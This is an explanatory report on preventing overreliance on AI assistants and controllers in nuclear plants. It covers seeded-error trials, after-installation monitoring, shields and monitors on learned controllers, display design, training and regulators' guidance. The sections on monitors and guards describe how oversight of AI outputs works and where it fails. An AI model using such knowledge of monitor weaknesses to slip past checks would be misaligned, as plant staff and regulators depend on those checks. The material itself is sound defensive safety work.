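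A mistake in a simulator damages nothing, so people may accept an output that they would question at a real plant. But the NRC points out that a test may also lack the conflict between safety and production that operators can face at work. Without pressure to keep the plant running, a crew may find it easier to reject the AI's advice and shut down.

On balance, a bad test result is more informative than a good one, because crews who expect trouble may catch errors they would otherwise miss. If they still accept 40 per cent of wrong outputs, there is little reason to think they would do better at work.

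Testers can reduce this effect by telling participants, truthfully, that the assistant may make mistakes as it would in service, without saying when or how often. Most scenarios should contain only correct outputs, including some on difficult events. Crews at one plant talk to each other, so different crews should receive different errors. Testers should explain each error as soon as the crew has finished, because a crew that went back to work still believing a wrong diagnosis would be a hazard.

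Staff running the test can also give the error away by leaning forward or falling silent when it appears. The results are more reliable if the person talking to the crew does not know which output is wrong and the people scoring the recordings do not know which version the crew received.

A licensee could measure how much expecting errors helps crews catch them by telling only half of the crews that the trial contains seeded errors. If the informed crews catch 90 per cent of the errors and the others catch 60 per cent, expectation makes a large difference. But the uninformed crews still know they are in a simulator, so even 60 per cent may be higher than the share they would catch at work.

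### Monitoring after installation

The NRC wants licensees to monitor performance for the life of the plant rather than repeat the whole validation at intervals. This monitoring programme should pay most attention to the actions that matter most to safety and find any decline before it compromises the plant. Licensees can look for such a decline during regular simulator training. When a significant failure occurs, the licensee should establish its cause and whether that cause could lead to other failures. If an AI assistant was involved, this means finding out whether it gave the same wrong output to other crews or plants.

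Software can record which outputs people accept and whether they open the sources first. The acceptance rate alone is a useful but incomplete warning. If the assistant in the signal-detection example is right 95 per cent of the time, its users accept about 92 per cent of all outputs in the first month and 97 per cent after a year. A rate above 95 per cent means that users are accepting some wrong outputs. A lower rate does not rule this out, because in the first month users accepted 40 per cent of the wrong outputs while rejecting some correct ones.

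To find the wrong outputs that people have accepted, someone has to recheck a sample independently, as with the cleared radiographs. If 1 per cent of outputs are wrong and users accept 64 per cent of those, a reviewer would have to recheck about 3,100 accepted outputs to find 20 wrong ones.

Seeded errors would give the same number much faster, but inserting them into live work could put a false instruction into the plant. Licensees can use them more safely in copies of completed cases or in routine simulator sessions, where they also serve as training. Live records are then most useful for deciding when to test again. If staff opened the source behind 60 per cent of outputs in the first month and now open it behind 15 per cent, the original trial result no longer describes how they work.

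## Designing systems and displays against overreliance

Designers should start with measures that protect the plant whether or not anyone is paying attention, such as a valve that physically cannot open too far. Better displays can then help staff catch the errors that remain, including those they might miss because they have stopped opening the sources behind AI outputs.

### Simpler technology and tighter limits

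Designers can prevent overreliance on AI by not installing it where it isn't needed. Adelard advises in its report for ONR that if a conventional algorithm can work out the right decision for every input, conventional software or hardware is likely to be the better choice. For example, a pump that must stop at 90°C needs only a temperature threshold.

Designers can also divide a job so that AI does only part of it. AIwire (2024) describes work at Argonne National Laboratory in which a physics-based tool diagnoses a fault and a language model explains the diagnosis to operators in plain terms. The diagnosis then doesn't depend on the language model, but the model could still misstate it, for example by turning "possible leak" into "leak", so the display should also show the tool's own result.

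Where a plant needs machine learning, designers can restrict the model's inputs and outputs. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a discussion paper from the Halden project, gives the example of a machine-learning controller that regulates the level of a tank in the chemical industry. Its developers could not use a classic controller, and the new one reportedly worked perfectly once trained. Bye learned of it from a conference presentation and gives no test data.

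To use such a controller in a nuclear plant, Bye would first confine it to a few inputs and outputs, so that engineers can test it for exactly its intended use. The NRC defines risk by asking what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are. Bye thinks engineers can answer the first two questions through confinement and testing, while back-up safety systems deal with the consequences.

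Testing is unlikely to establish how often the controller will fail. Bye estimates that nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence would take about three million independent trials without a failure. A fast simulator might run that many, but the result would apply only if the simulated conditions matched those in the plant. The safety argument therefore has to depend mostly on the back-up system.

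Suppose the controller is limited to opening the tank's inlet valve between 20 and 70 per cent, and a separate float switch shuts off the supply if the water gets too high. The tank will not overflow just because an operator has stopped watching it. But this protection depends on the switch not sharing the controller's level sensor. If they shared a sensor and it stuck at a low reading, the controller would keep filling the tank and the switch would never shut off the supply.

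### Guards on learned controllers

A fixed limit can be too strict in some plant conditions and too loose in others. *Shielding* is a method that recalculates the permitted range as conditions change and corrects any command outside it. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) uses a simple version:

applied command = the permitted command closest to the one the AI requested

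If the permitted valve range is 40 to 60 per cent and the AI requests 75, the shield applies 60. An operator who sees only the valve position will think the AI chose a sensible setting, so the display should report each correction. Frequent corrections are a sign that the AI is going wrong.

*GURU* (2026), a design for reactor control, discards a bad command, applies a conventional protective action and alerts the human supervisor. The supervisor learns of the problem at once, but may have to take over an unfamiliar situation. The gate that would reject commands is still a research target, so no one has measured how well it works.

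*A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) describes such limits in a simulated reactor. A conventional algorithm keeps the flow above 720 kilograms a second through one pump and above 1,000 through another, and keeps the temperature at a heat exchanger outlet at or below 890 kelvin (617°C). The researchers chose these limits partly because a fast model of the reactor could predict the quantities accurately. A guard that relies on predictions can fail if the model is not updated when the plant changes.

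Learned controllers need guards. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) reports that controllers trained to imitate an expert control program sometimes broke the limits of a simulated reactor during 48-hour runs, though usually by a small amount. The test runs were new but came from the same distribution as the training runs, so they do not show how the controllers would behave in unfamiliar conditions.

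An independent calculation can guard against errors in AI-generated advice and documents. According to ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, participants in an international project suggested checking AI outputs against rules or physics models when the stakes are high. This works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. If AI proposes 1,000 designs for a component and only 20 are good, the tool is still useful as long as a conventional calculation can reliably identify those 20.

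### Monitors and the operating envelope

Adelard's report for ONR describes three kinds of automatic monitor. The table applies them to the cooling valve from the earlier example, which an AI system may set between 40 and 60 per cent open.

| Monitor | What it watches | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Inputs and surroundings | The cooling water is warmer than in any test | Engineers may be unable to define every unsuitable input |
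| Health | The model's internal state | The model's setting changes sharply when its inputs barely change | The signal comes from the model that may be wrong |
| Behaviour | Outputs | The AI requests 75 per cent | A wrong setting of 55 per cent passes |

Designers also need to plan what happens after each monitor finds a problem. Adelard expects that a conventional system will seldom be able to take over the AI's task, so control will probably pass to a person. The system should enter a safe state first, as with the glovebox robot, to give the operator time to understand the situation.

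To decide when a monitor should act, engineers need to define three regions of plant conditions. In the *safe region*, the system causes no hazard. In the *effective region*, specifications and tests indicate that the AI does its job well. The *operating envelope* is the range in which the licensee intends to use the system, and it should lie inside both of the others.

Suppose engineers have shown that valve settings between 40 and 60 per cent cannot overheat the equipment while the cooling water is below 26°C. Tests show that the AI chooses good settings when the water is between 4 and 22°C, and the licensee permits its use between 6 and 20°C.

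| Water temperature | Where the system is | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 15°C | Inside the envelope | The AI controls the valve |
| 21°C | Outside the envelope, but still safe and effective | The AI can continue for a short time while staff find the cause |
| 24°C | Safe, but no longer effective | A guard fixes the valve at 60 per cent and alerts the operator |
| 27°C | Neither safe nor effective | Independent protection shuts down the equipment |

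The two-degree margins give people time to respond before the AI becomes unreliable. A real system has many inputs, and its effective region has no such clear boundary. Adelard warns ONR that a model can still fail in a few places inside that region. A narrow envelope is easier to monitor but reduces the benefit of AI. At the extreme, a licensee could permit only inputs that it has already tested, but the AI could then do little more than repeat known answers.

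No simple instrument can show whether a photograph of a weld resembles the model's training images, the way a thermometer shows whether water is above 20°C. Developers usually build monitors for unfamiliar inputs from the same training data as the model, so a gap in the data can affect both. These monitors also depend on the training data matching what the plant will produce, and adding one can reduce the model's accuracy. Adelard therefore advises ONR not to rely heavily on these monitors.

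Controlling the surroundings is sometimes easier than detecting unfamiliar inputs. In the glovebox example, a failed lamp led the AI to mistake a shadow for the edge of a container. A second lamp and a light meter that stops the robot in poor light would prevent that error, and technicians can test both. These additions would not help with a reflective lid that the model has never encountered.

### Separating advice from instruments

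Limits and monitors do not catch wrong outputs that look normal, such as a believable diagnosis of the wrong fault. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, divides remedies for overreliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them judge the AI system's reliability. The evidence on how displays affect acceptance of wrong AI outputs does not come from licensed reactor crews.

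The most basic measure is to show operators which information comes from AI. *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, a policy statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), calls for systems to label AI outputs and identify their sources. In a control room, AI advice could have its own area of the screen, away from the readings of qualified instruments, which the licensee has shown will work in the conditions where they are needed. If software estimates a tank level, the estimate should appear beside the measured level and never replace it.

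The argument for keeping AI outputs separate from plant readings is sound, but little direct evidence shows that separation changes what people do. A label shows where an output came from, not whether it is wrong, and in Skitka's flight simulation the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no measurable difference. Separation also takes time, since the operator has to compare two parts of the screen. It is hardest to maintain when the AI is meant to combine many readings into one easy summary.

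### Linking claims to evidence

A link from each claim to its source makes an output quicker to check. For a document assistant, the link should open the exact passage, including any conditions around it. For a diagnosis, it should lead to live readings. Cho and Lee's design, for example, shows the current value, setpoint and trend of each variable in a procedure's entry conditions.

The best evidence comes from the online Mars-landing experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, in which some participants first saw information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry. When the AI was wrong, final agreement with it fell towards 40 per cent as participants received more of this background, a statistically significant effect. Participants with the background also reported more effort and mental demand.

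This result is encouraging, but the AI failed in particular weather, and only participants who saw the background knew what the weather was. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of having the relevant information than for any way of displaying it. Even with that information, members of the public accepted roughly two in five of the wrong recommendations. Asking them to rate each chart of the proposed landing as good, bad or uncertain did not significantly reduce that proportion.

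A source link that nobody opens can do harm because it makes an answer look well supported. Designers can reduce this risk by displaying the key instrument reading or sentence itself, although a screen has room for only a few.

### Showing uncertainty and alternatives

If a system shows how uncertain each output is, people can concentrate on checking the doubtful ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and 40 of these are among the 200 with the lowest confidence. Someone who checks those 200 carefully will find that one in five is wrong. People may be tempted to skip the other 800 because they contain only ten errors, but those ten could include unfamiliar faults that the model misclassified with high confidence.

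In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants first worked with plain AI advice and then with an added aid. Showing the AI's confidence helped them follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Because the plain advice always came first, practice may account for some of the improvement. Displaying the AI's past performance seemed to make people rely on it more even when it was wrong, perhaps because a good record is reassuring even though it doesn't show whether the current advice is correct.

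HFES also wants displays to show the reliability of the sensors that feed an AI system. This information may be more useful than the model's confidence, because a message such as "diagnosis uses level sensor B, which disagrees with A and C" gives an operator something to check. A licensee should display the model's confidence value only after comparing it with the results of many real cases.

Displays should show alternative diagnoses beside the main one, with the reading that would distinguish them, such as "Filter blocked: pressure drop high. Line leaking: pressure drop normal or low." The alternatives can stop operators from settling on one explanation too early, but they take time to read and don't help if the real fault isn't listed.

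### When explanations help

An explanation can make a wrong output more convincing. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research in which explanations supporting an AI prediction increased overreliance, because people tended to believe long, plausible text without checking its accuracy or logic. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites studies that link more elaborate explanations with more overreliance. Its own experiment compared a dashboard with an AI chat interface for industrial tasks. It measured how willing people said they were to rely on each, which does not show how often they would accept a wrong answer.

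*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online participants on teaching decisions. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it made more wrong decisions than people who had no AI. Given only the AI's answer, tutors were wrong on 66 per cent of these questions and online participants on 76 per cent. When the AI also gave written reasons, the two groups no longer differed significantly, so the tutors' expertise may have protected them less. Highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect on overreliance. In *Engaging with AI*, neither written nor visual explanations made a significant difference.

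Explanations help mainly when they make an error quicker to find. In the letdown-line example, the AI might explain its wrong diagnosis in either of these ways:

- "The reduced flow is consistent with a blocked filter, a common cause of this pattern."
- "A blocked filter should raise the pressure drop across it. Normal: 0.4 bar. Now: 0.4 bar."

Both explanations are accurate, but the general one gives the operator a reason to agree, while the one with the pressure readings lets the operator see the mistake in seconds. If including the readings cuts a check from ten minutes to 30 seconds, and the tool is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, operators will spend 50 minutes on average to find each error instead of nearly 17 hours. The readings must come directly from the instrument, because a language model could generate false ones.

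Specialists disagree about how much explanation to demand from AI systems. HFES wants AI systems in safety-critical work to give a reason for each recommendation. Adelard told ONR that current AI cannot meaningfully explain why it produced an output, although some simpler models, such as decision trees, are easier to follow. Bye also doubts that AI can reveal its inner workings, but thinks it may be able to give the reasons and judgements behind a conclusion. It would be safer for a plant to ask for evidence that an operator can check than for the model's account of its own reasoning.

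Research on conventional automation supports some of this caution. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, conclude that making automation's actions visible may help people when the automation controls individual components, but they warn against assuming the same for automation that behaves more like an agent.

### Asking for a judgement first

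A display can withhold the AI's advice until the user has recorded a judgement, so the user has to look at the plant before the advice can influence them. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) gives a reason to try this, because people in the experiments it describes became more overreliant on ready-made recommendations with repeated use, even when the sessions were short and spread over a longer period. They also relied on the AI much more appropriately in easy decisions than in difficult ones, where help would matter most.

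Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer also reveals disagreements. Suppose an engineer is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the AI in 5 per cent, and their errors are independent. In 14 per cent of cases exactly one of them is wrong, so their answers differ and somebody can investigate. Both are wrong in only 0.5 per cent of cases, though the real figure will be higher because some faults are hard for both.

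There is little direct evidence for this design. Every participant in the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues judged first, so it cannot show how much judging first helps. People may still switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, as clinicians did in the studies Stein cites. They may also keep a wrong judgement and reject good advice, or enter a careless guess just to unlock the screen.

The delay from requiring an initial judgement is easily worthwhile for a maintenance decision due next week. If an alarm requires action within ten minutes, a judgement that takes four minutes uses up much of the available time. A sensible compromise would be to require an initial judgement for slow decisions and, in urgent ones, to show the relevant readings before the recommendation.

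Bye suggests keeping operators engaged by having a language model mix good and bad advice at random, and calls this "a wild idea". Like other seeded errors, the bad advice should be used only in a simulator, not in a working control room.

### Advice that adapts to workload

An overloaded operator may accept advice without reading it, so some designers want software to estimate workload and adjust its help. The estimate can easily be wrong, because an operator who has not touched the controls for five minutes may be thinking hard or may have stopped paying attention. Adjusting the help can also cause errors of omission. If the software holds back minor warnings during a busy period, an operator who doesn't know this may assume that nothing else is wrong.

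Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, propose a system of this kind for digital control rooms. It has four main parts:

- One program matches each step of a written procedure to the buttons and screens the operator will need.
- A computer model of human thinking simulates the operator's work and predicts workload and the time required.
- A language model, drawing on the NRC's human reliability method, estimates the probability of a mistake.
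- A "safety gate" combines the estimates and decides how much the software may do.

The time estimate follows a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.28 and a long tail of slow performances. If the median time for a task is 5 minutes and the crew has 7, the chance of running out of time is about 11 per cent. With 10 minutes, it falls to 0.7 per cent.

If the estimated risk is low, the gate may let the software help the operator find the right screen. If the operator is overloaded or likely to make a mistake, the software may only suggest actions and explain the risk, and a person must approve them. This keeps the software from acting alone at a dangerous moment, but it requires careful approval when the operator is least able to give it. The gate's inputs are mainly about the chance of human error, and an operator with plenty of time can still receive a wrong suggestion.

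The language model's risk estimate may also be too slow, since it takes up to 150 seconds in complex situations. In the letdown example, an estimate that started when the AI gave its diagnosis at 18 seconds could arrive just 12 seconds before the supervisor opened the wrong procedure.

Xiao and colleagues tested parts of the system with graduate students, not licensed operators. Each student followed reactor shutdown procedures on a simulator for 20 to 40 minutes under time pressure, while software recorded their screen and cursor movements. The paper first gives the number of students as three and later as six. Six is more likely, because the paper reports about three hours of data and three students could have produced at most two.

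The students' recorded times reportedly matched the model's predictions closely, and their workload ratings on questionnaires were similar to its estimates. This modestly supports the model of the operator. The published workload scores for three control-room roles, such as 56 out of 100 for the busiest, are the model's predictions, not measurements of a working crew. The error probabilities also came from software.

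According to the abstract, the system can restrain unsafe recommendations, but the paper reports no trial in which people received its advice, and none that tested the gate with a deliberately wrong suggestion. The students also used a paper card to mark each action before and after doing it, which effectively eliminated errors of omission. The study therefore can't show whether the software would prevent such errors, or whether an overloaded operator would read a suggestion before approving it.

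## Training, procedures and regulators' expectations

Even with guards and displays, staff still have to catch some wrong outputs. After installation, whether they do depends partly on how the licensee trains them, what its procedures require, and whether anyone notices when checking declines.

### Being warned and being caught out

Stein reports that aviation training reduces automation bias, particularly when it exposes people to deliberate automation failures instead of only warning them that failures are possible. Some bias remains with either kind of training. For engineers who use an AI assistant, training can include seeded errors, so that an engineer may approve a wrong answer and then find out it was wrong.

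In Skitka's flight simulation, teaching students about errors of commission (following the aid's wrong instructions) and errors of omission (missing problems the aid didn't flag) reduced only errors of commission. Experiencing the aid's failures isn't enough on its own either, since students still followed most of its wrong instructions even though it failed 12 times in about an hour. Trainees probably also need to see the evidence they overlooked.

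For the letdown-line leak, an instructor could give a crew several correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, "Letdown filter blocked". Afterwards the instructor could replay the recording, stop it where the pressure-drop gauge contradicted the diagnosis, and ask who checked the gauge. The next session should use a different fault, or the crew will learn only to distrust diagnoses of a blocked filter. This kind of feedback has some support from the small trial of nine trainee inspectors, whose detection rates appeared to rise when they saw their hits and misses.

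Training can also expose crews to errors that they would rarely meet at work. If an assistant gives a crew one diagnosis a week and is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the crew will meet a wrong diagnosis about once in two years. Inserting two errors into each of four training periods a year would expose the crew to 16 in the same time. Most outputs in training should still be correct, because a crew that sees errors constantly may conclude that the simulator's assistant is worse than the real one.

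Stein wants staff to know what data the system learned from, which kinds of problems make it less reliable, and how automation bias arises in their own task. He compares this to knowing the limits of a computer code used for safety analysis. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say training may also need to cover how to recognise an AI failure, how to take control or correct the output, and how to return the AI to service.

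Adelard's report for ONR lists the competences that an operator of an AI system needs. They include general digital skills, basic computing, an understanding of data and AI, sensitivity to ambiguous language, ethical judgement and knowledge of the nuclear task. Knowledge of the task probably matters most, since an engineer who cannot diagnose a pump without the software has little basis for rejecting its output. Adelard also recommends research to define these competences, so a licensee has no agreed qualification to train people for.

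### Practice without the AI

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not respond with the manual actions needed to recover, and the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Stein cautions against attributing the accident to automation bias alone, but uses it to show that skills shaped by automation can fail when the automation stops.

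To counter overreliance in document review, he proposes that staff do selected tasks without AI on a fixed schedule. This works only if the licensee keeps the underlying data, the manual procedures and conventional analysis tools, such as its old search software, after it adopts an AI assistant.

Doing one review in ten by hand takes little extra time. If a review takes ten hours by hand and five with AI, ten reviews take 100 hours by hand and 50 with AI. With one done by hand and nine with AI, they take 55 hours, so the licensee keeps 90 per cent of the time saved. It can also compare the errors that later come to light from each kind of review.

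The evidence for this measure is indirect. It shows that unused skills fade, but not how much practice a nuclear engineer needs to keep them. The three regulators suggest considering a minimum qualification for AI-assisted jobs, with enough qualified people to back each other up. Without one, a licensee might hire less experienced reviewers because the software does the difficult work, and then rely on them to catch errors in that work.

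### Checks that start from the source

A document signed by two people may have had only one check. Suppose an AI drafts a licence application and omits a condition in the original analysis about a pump's inlet valves. If the author and the reviewer both read only the draft, neither will see that the condition is missing, and nor would a third person who read only the draft. A reviewer who read the original analysis first would know to look for the condition.

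A second signature can reduce protection if each signer assumes the other has checked the sources. In Skitka's study, pairs who shared one automated aid did no better than individuals, but inspectors who worked separately in Bertović's study showed no loss of effort.

Stein recommends that, for conclusions that matter to safety, a qualified reviewer should form an initial assessment before seeing the AI's output. A procedure for the licence application could put this into four steps:

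1. The reviewer reads the original analysis and lists its conclusions and the conditions attached to them.
2. The reviewer saves the list so that nobody can change it later.
3. The reviewer opens the AI draft and compares it with the list.
4. If they differ, someone settles the difference from the original analysis, not by asking the AI again.

This procedure takes longer than reading the draft, so Stein would reserve it for findings that could do serious harm if they were wrong. He reports no trial of the complete procedure, and there is little evidence that judging first protects people.

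US quality-assurance regulations require someone other than the original designer to verify a safety-related design. An engineer who does this with the same AI assistant the designer used might satisfy the rule's wording but defeat its purpose. The licensee's procedure therefore needs to specify which sources the verifier must open and which tools they may not use.

### A named person with time to check

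Adelard's report for ONR distinguishes role, moral, legal and causal responsibility. If a pump fails because an engineer approved an AI-written instruction with the wrong torque value, the engineer has role responsibility, because checking the instruction was their job. The engineer shares causal responsibility with the model, which produced the wrong value, and perhaps with a manager who allowed only two minutes for the check. If the vendor knew about the fault and kept quiet, it bears moral responsibility. Legal responsibility for the plant's safety stays mainly with the licensee, regardless of who approved the instruction.

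Stein wants the person who approves an AI finding to be clearly responsible for its correctness, so that nobody can shift responsibility to the team, the procedure or the system's good record. The evidence that naming someone changes behaviour is weak, because pilots whom researchers made accountable for their performance did no better. A more practical benefit is that the named person can record what they examined. An auditor can test an entry such as "Compared the torque with the current drawing", but not a signature alone.

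People must also be able to disagree with the AI without repercussions. Stein warns that a formal requirement for independent review will fail if people are penalised, through schedule pressure or by irritated managers, for challenging the output. A licensee could require the same short explanation for accepting a significant output as for rejecting it, so that agreeing is not the easier choice.

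### Records of overrides and accepted errors

A useful record contains the AI's output, the model version, the sources the person opened, the decision and, once known, the correct answer. Licensees tend to hear about overrides because someone has to do something different from what the AI suggested. An accepted error goes unnoticed until something reveals it, such as a technician opening a pump and finding a cracked shaft where the software had diagnosed misalignment. Staff then need to mark the original diagnosis as wrong in the record.

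Finding one error can help a licensee find others. If the assistant gave the wrong torque for one flange, the licensee can search the log for every instruction the same model version gave about similar flanges. Stein points out that people miss such common-cause errors when they review conclusions one at a time.

He also proposes tracking how often people modify the AI's recommendations, how thoroughly they verify them, and how many planted errors they find in blind tests. On its own, a falling modification rate could mean either that the model has improved or that reviewers have stopped reading. Suppose reviewers changed 60 of 1,000 outputs in the first quarter and 20 of 1,000 a year later. If they also caught 18 of 20 planted errors at first and 11 of 20 a year later, they are probably checking less, since chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 3 per cent of the time.

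The software has to make this record-keeping possible. Adelard advises ONR that an AI system should keep logs, trace results to the data behind them, and let users correct an output or return to a trusted earlier state. Stein would add periodic audits of the people as well as the model, to check whether the practice sessions take place and whether the recorded disagreements are substantive. Nobody has yet shown that such monitoring reduces the number of AI errors people accept in a nuclear plant. It is mainly useful because it can reveal a decline in human checking that the AI's accuracy figures would not show.

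### When the model changes

Users gradually learn where a system goes wrong, and an update can make that knowledge obsolete. For example, engineers may have learned that their assistant confuses leaks with blocked filters, so they always check the pressure drop. If a new version makes this distinction well but misreads slow valve failures, the engineers will be checking for the wrong error, even though the system's overall accuracy is higher.

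The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC advise designing training that can adapt as the AI evolves. A licensee could do this by keeping the old version in service until it has run the new one on a fixed set of past cases and listed the answers that changed. A short briefing may be enough if only the wording differs. If the new version makes different kinds of errors, staff need new exercises with deliberately planted errors, and earlier results on how many errors they catch no longer apply. The licensee would also need a contract that prevents the vendor from changing the model without notice. This approach is based on reasoning about how people learn rather than a trial with plant staff.

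### Human factors advice in the 2024 paper

The joint paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators gives the most detailed advice on these subjects that all three have endorsed. The table applies this advice to a hypothetical AI assistant that diagnoses pump faults.

| Subject | Advice from CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC | Possible application |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Describe what the AI is for, which duties it takes over or creates, how people interact with it and whether they can intervene | The assistant suggests faults for maintenance planning, and nobody may use it to decide whether to stop a pump |
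| Allocation of functions | Weigh the strengths and weaknesses of people and technology, and allow for the supervision that a machine requires | The engineers' schedule includes time to check diagnoses |
| Monitoring | Work out how people will monitor the AI and how it will monitor itself | Each month, an engineer compares diagnoses with what technicians found inside the pumps |
| Handover | Establish how people or the AI will recognise the need for intervention, how control passes, and when the AI can have it back | After a serious misdiagnosis, engineers work from the vibration records until they have found the cause |
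| Trust | Find a level between routine second-guessing and complete acceptance, and guard against complacency throughout the system's life | The display marks a diagnosis as doubtful when two sensors disagree |
| Safety culture | Confirm that the AI's decisions put safety first, and use what monitoring reveals to adjust the model or return functions to people | If engineers stop challenging diagnoses during busy outages, managers withdraw the assistant from outage work |

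Most of this advice lists things to consider. For example, the regulators tell licensees to think about how control passes from the AI to a person, but they set no time limit and prescribe no test. That is reasonable for a paper covering everything from document search to reactor control, but two licensees could both claim to have followed the advice and end up with very different protection.

According to its disclaimer, the paper does not represent "either requirements or guidance" from any of the three bodies. Any future rules or guidance would go through each regulator's normal process. Acceptance by one regulator doesn't bind the others, so British approval of a tool doesn't permit a vendor to sell it in Canada.

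The regulators also describe how a licensee might proceed without AI-specific rules. For an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions, the licensee would collect the existing standards on control rooms, software and safety classification, identify what they don't cover, and find other protection for those gaps. The regulators thought AI-specific nuclear standards were unlikely to be ready soon.

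### Rules, guidance and research in late 2026

A licensee needs to know which documents it must follow, which it may depart from with good reason, and which contain only suggestions. The table includes two international bodies: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), part of the United Nations system, and the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD.

| | Binding on licensees | Official guidance | Research, discussion and plans |
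|---|---|---|---|
| **UK** | Legislation and the conditions of each site licence | ONR's principles for assessing safety | Adelard's studies and the two AI sandboxes |
| **US** | Federal regulations and each plant's licence | NRC regulatory guides and review criteria | The NRC's AI strategies and its study of regulatory gaps |
| **Canada** | The Nuclear Safety and Control Act, regulations and licences | CNSC regulatory documents, some of which licences make binding | The 2024 joint paper |
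| **IAEA** | Nothing directly | Safety standards | A 2025 publication on deploying AI |
| **NEA** | Nothing | Nothing specific to AI | A 2026 report on real-time monitoring |

The binding rules apply to AI without mentioning it. British site licences, for example, require suitable training for people whose work may affect safety, and allow only people with suitable qualifications and experience to do that work. Both conditions apply to an engineer who approves pump diagnoses, whether a colleague or software produced them.

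ONR wrote *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026) for the energy ministry, DESNZ, to show other countries how Britain complies with the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The report confirms that licensees have primary responsibility for safety under UK law and must show that they meet relevant good practice. It also presents the AI sandbox as an example for other regulators, but the sandboxes set no requirements. Adelard, a consultancy, has given ONR a route map for regulating AI, with immediate, short-term and long-term phases of work. The route map is advice to the regulator and places no duty on a plant.

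In the United States, the NRC began a review in June 2023 of whether its rules could accommodate AI. Its October 2024 report covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and found the framework generally sufficient, though some areas might benefit from clarification or guidance. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), the NRC's Matt Dennis called the regulations fairly flexible, but said that verifying explainability was a more nuanced matter. The report's finding means that the NRC can regulate AI under its present rules, but those rules may still not tell a licensee how to prevent overreliance.

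The NRC's AI strategies are not rules. In *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which covers 2023 to 2027, Dennis, Lalain and colleagues (2023) anticipated more AI in the activities that the NRC regulates. Flanders's later *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* is mainly about the agency's own use of AI. The NRC released it on 29 September 2025 to meet federal requirements for government agencies.

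The NRC had not published its revised AI strategy by early November 2026. According to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, officials said in September that they expected it within months, with goals for 2027 and beyond. The newest strategy listed on the NRC's web page *Super Intelligence* (2026), last reviewed on 4 November, is still the one from September 2025. The page's title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, under which the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. Both terms refer to the same technologies, so a thorough search for NRC documents needs both.

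The NRC is also training its own staff. Caroline Carusone, its chief AI officer, told the September workshop that employees should learn when AI is appropriate, how to validate and challenge its output, and when human judgement must prevail. FedScoop does not report whether the training includes practice with deliberately planted errors.

A search found no binding requirement or formal guidance in Canada specific to AI in nuclear plants, though the CNSC's general requirements still apply. According to Stein's summary, the IAEA's 2025 publication covers human factors, explainability and risk-based deployment. Stein calls it guidance, but it belongs to the agency's Nuclear Energy Series, which is separate from its safety standards.

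The NEA's report comes from RegLab, a project in which regulators, licensees and technologists work through a hypothetical use of a new technology. The NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes the first case, an AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. Regulators supporting the project include those of Canada, France, Japan, Spain, the UK and the US. About 30 people attended a two-day workshop in Toronto in October 2025, according to the NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*.

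Participants thought such a system could detect problems earlier and improve safety margins. They concluded that explainability alone is not enough where the safety consequences are high, and that the plant still needs several layers of defence. According to ANS, they were particularly cautious about using the AI to justify running the plant closer to its operating limits, and insisted on diverse and redundant barriers. One option they discussed was using AI as a secondary analysis alongside conventional methods. An operator who missed an AI error would then still have the conventional result, provided staff kept reading it.

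The participants also worried about the loss of human skills, and noted that giving regulators live plant data could shift legal responsibility. The NEA reports recommendations for working groups on testing standards, practical limits on AI applications, remaining risks, and training for both developers and users. The report is good evidence of what specialists from several countries agree on, but because the case was hypothetical, it does not measure how operators behave.

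### What a safety case can claim for a human check

A safety case is a licensee's written argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. "A human remains in the loop" is a poor claim because no test could show it to be false. A licensee could make a more useful claim about pump diagnoses: "Before anyone schedules work, a qualified engineer who has not seen the AI's diagnosis examines the vibration record. This check detects at least 70 per cent of wrong diagnoses of the kinds tested." The licensee would need separate evidence that engineers follow this procedure and that the check achieves the stated detection rate.

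| Part of the claim | Suitable evidence | Inadequate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer works independently | Logs showing that the engineer recorded a diagnosis before opening the AI's | Two signatures |
| There is enough time | Timed trials on an ordinary working day | The time allowance in the procedure |
| The engineer detects errors | Blind trials with seeded errors of varied difficulty | The AI's accuracy, or the engineers' confidence in themselves |
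| The engineer can stop the work | Drills in which engineers reject a diagnosis and the job is rescheduled | A "reject" button on the screen |
| Performance lasts | Repeated trials and records of how often people open the sources | A single trial before installation |

The size of the trial limits the detection rate that a licensee can claim. If nine engineers each receive one wrong diagnosis and all nine catch it, the licensee can claim a rate of at least 70 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If one of the nine misses the error, the rate it can claim falls to about 57 per cent. Claiming 90 per cent would take 29 engineers and no misses.

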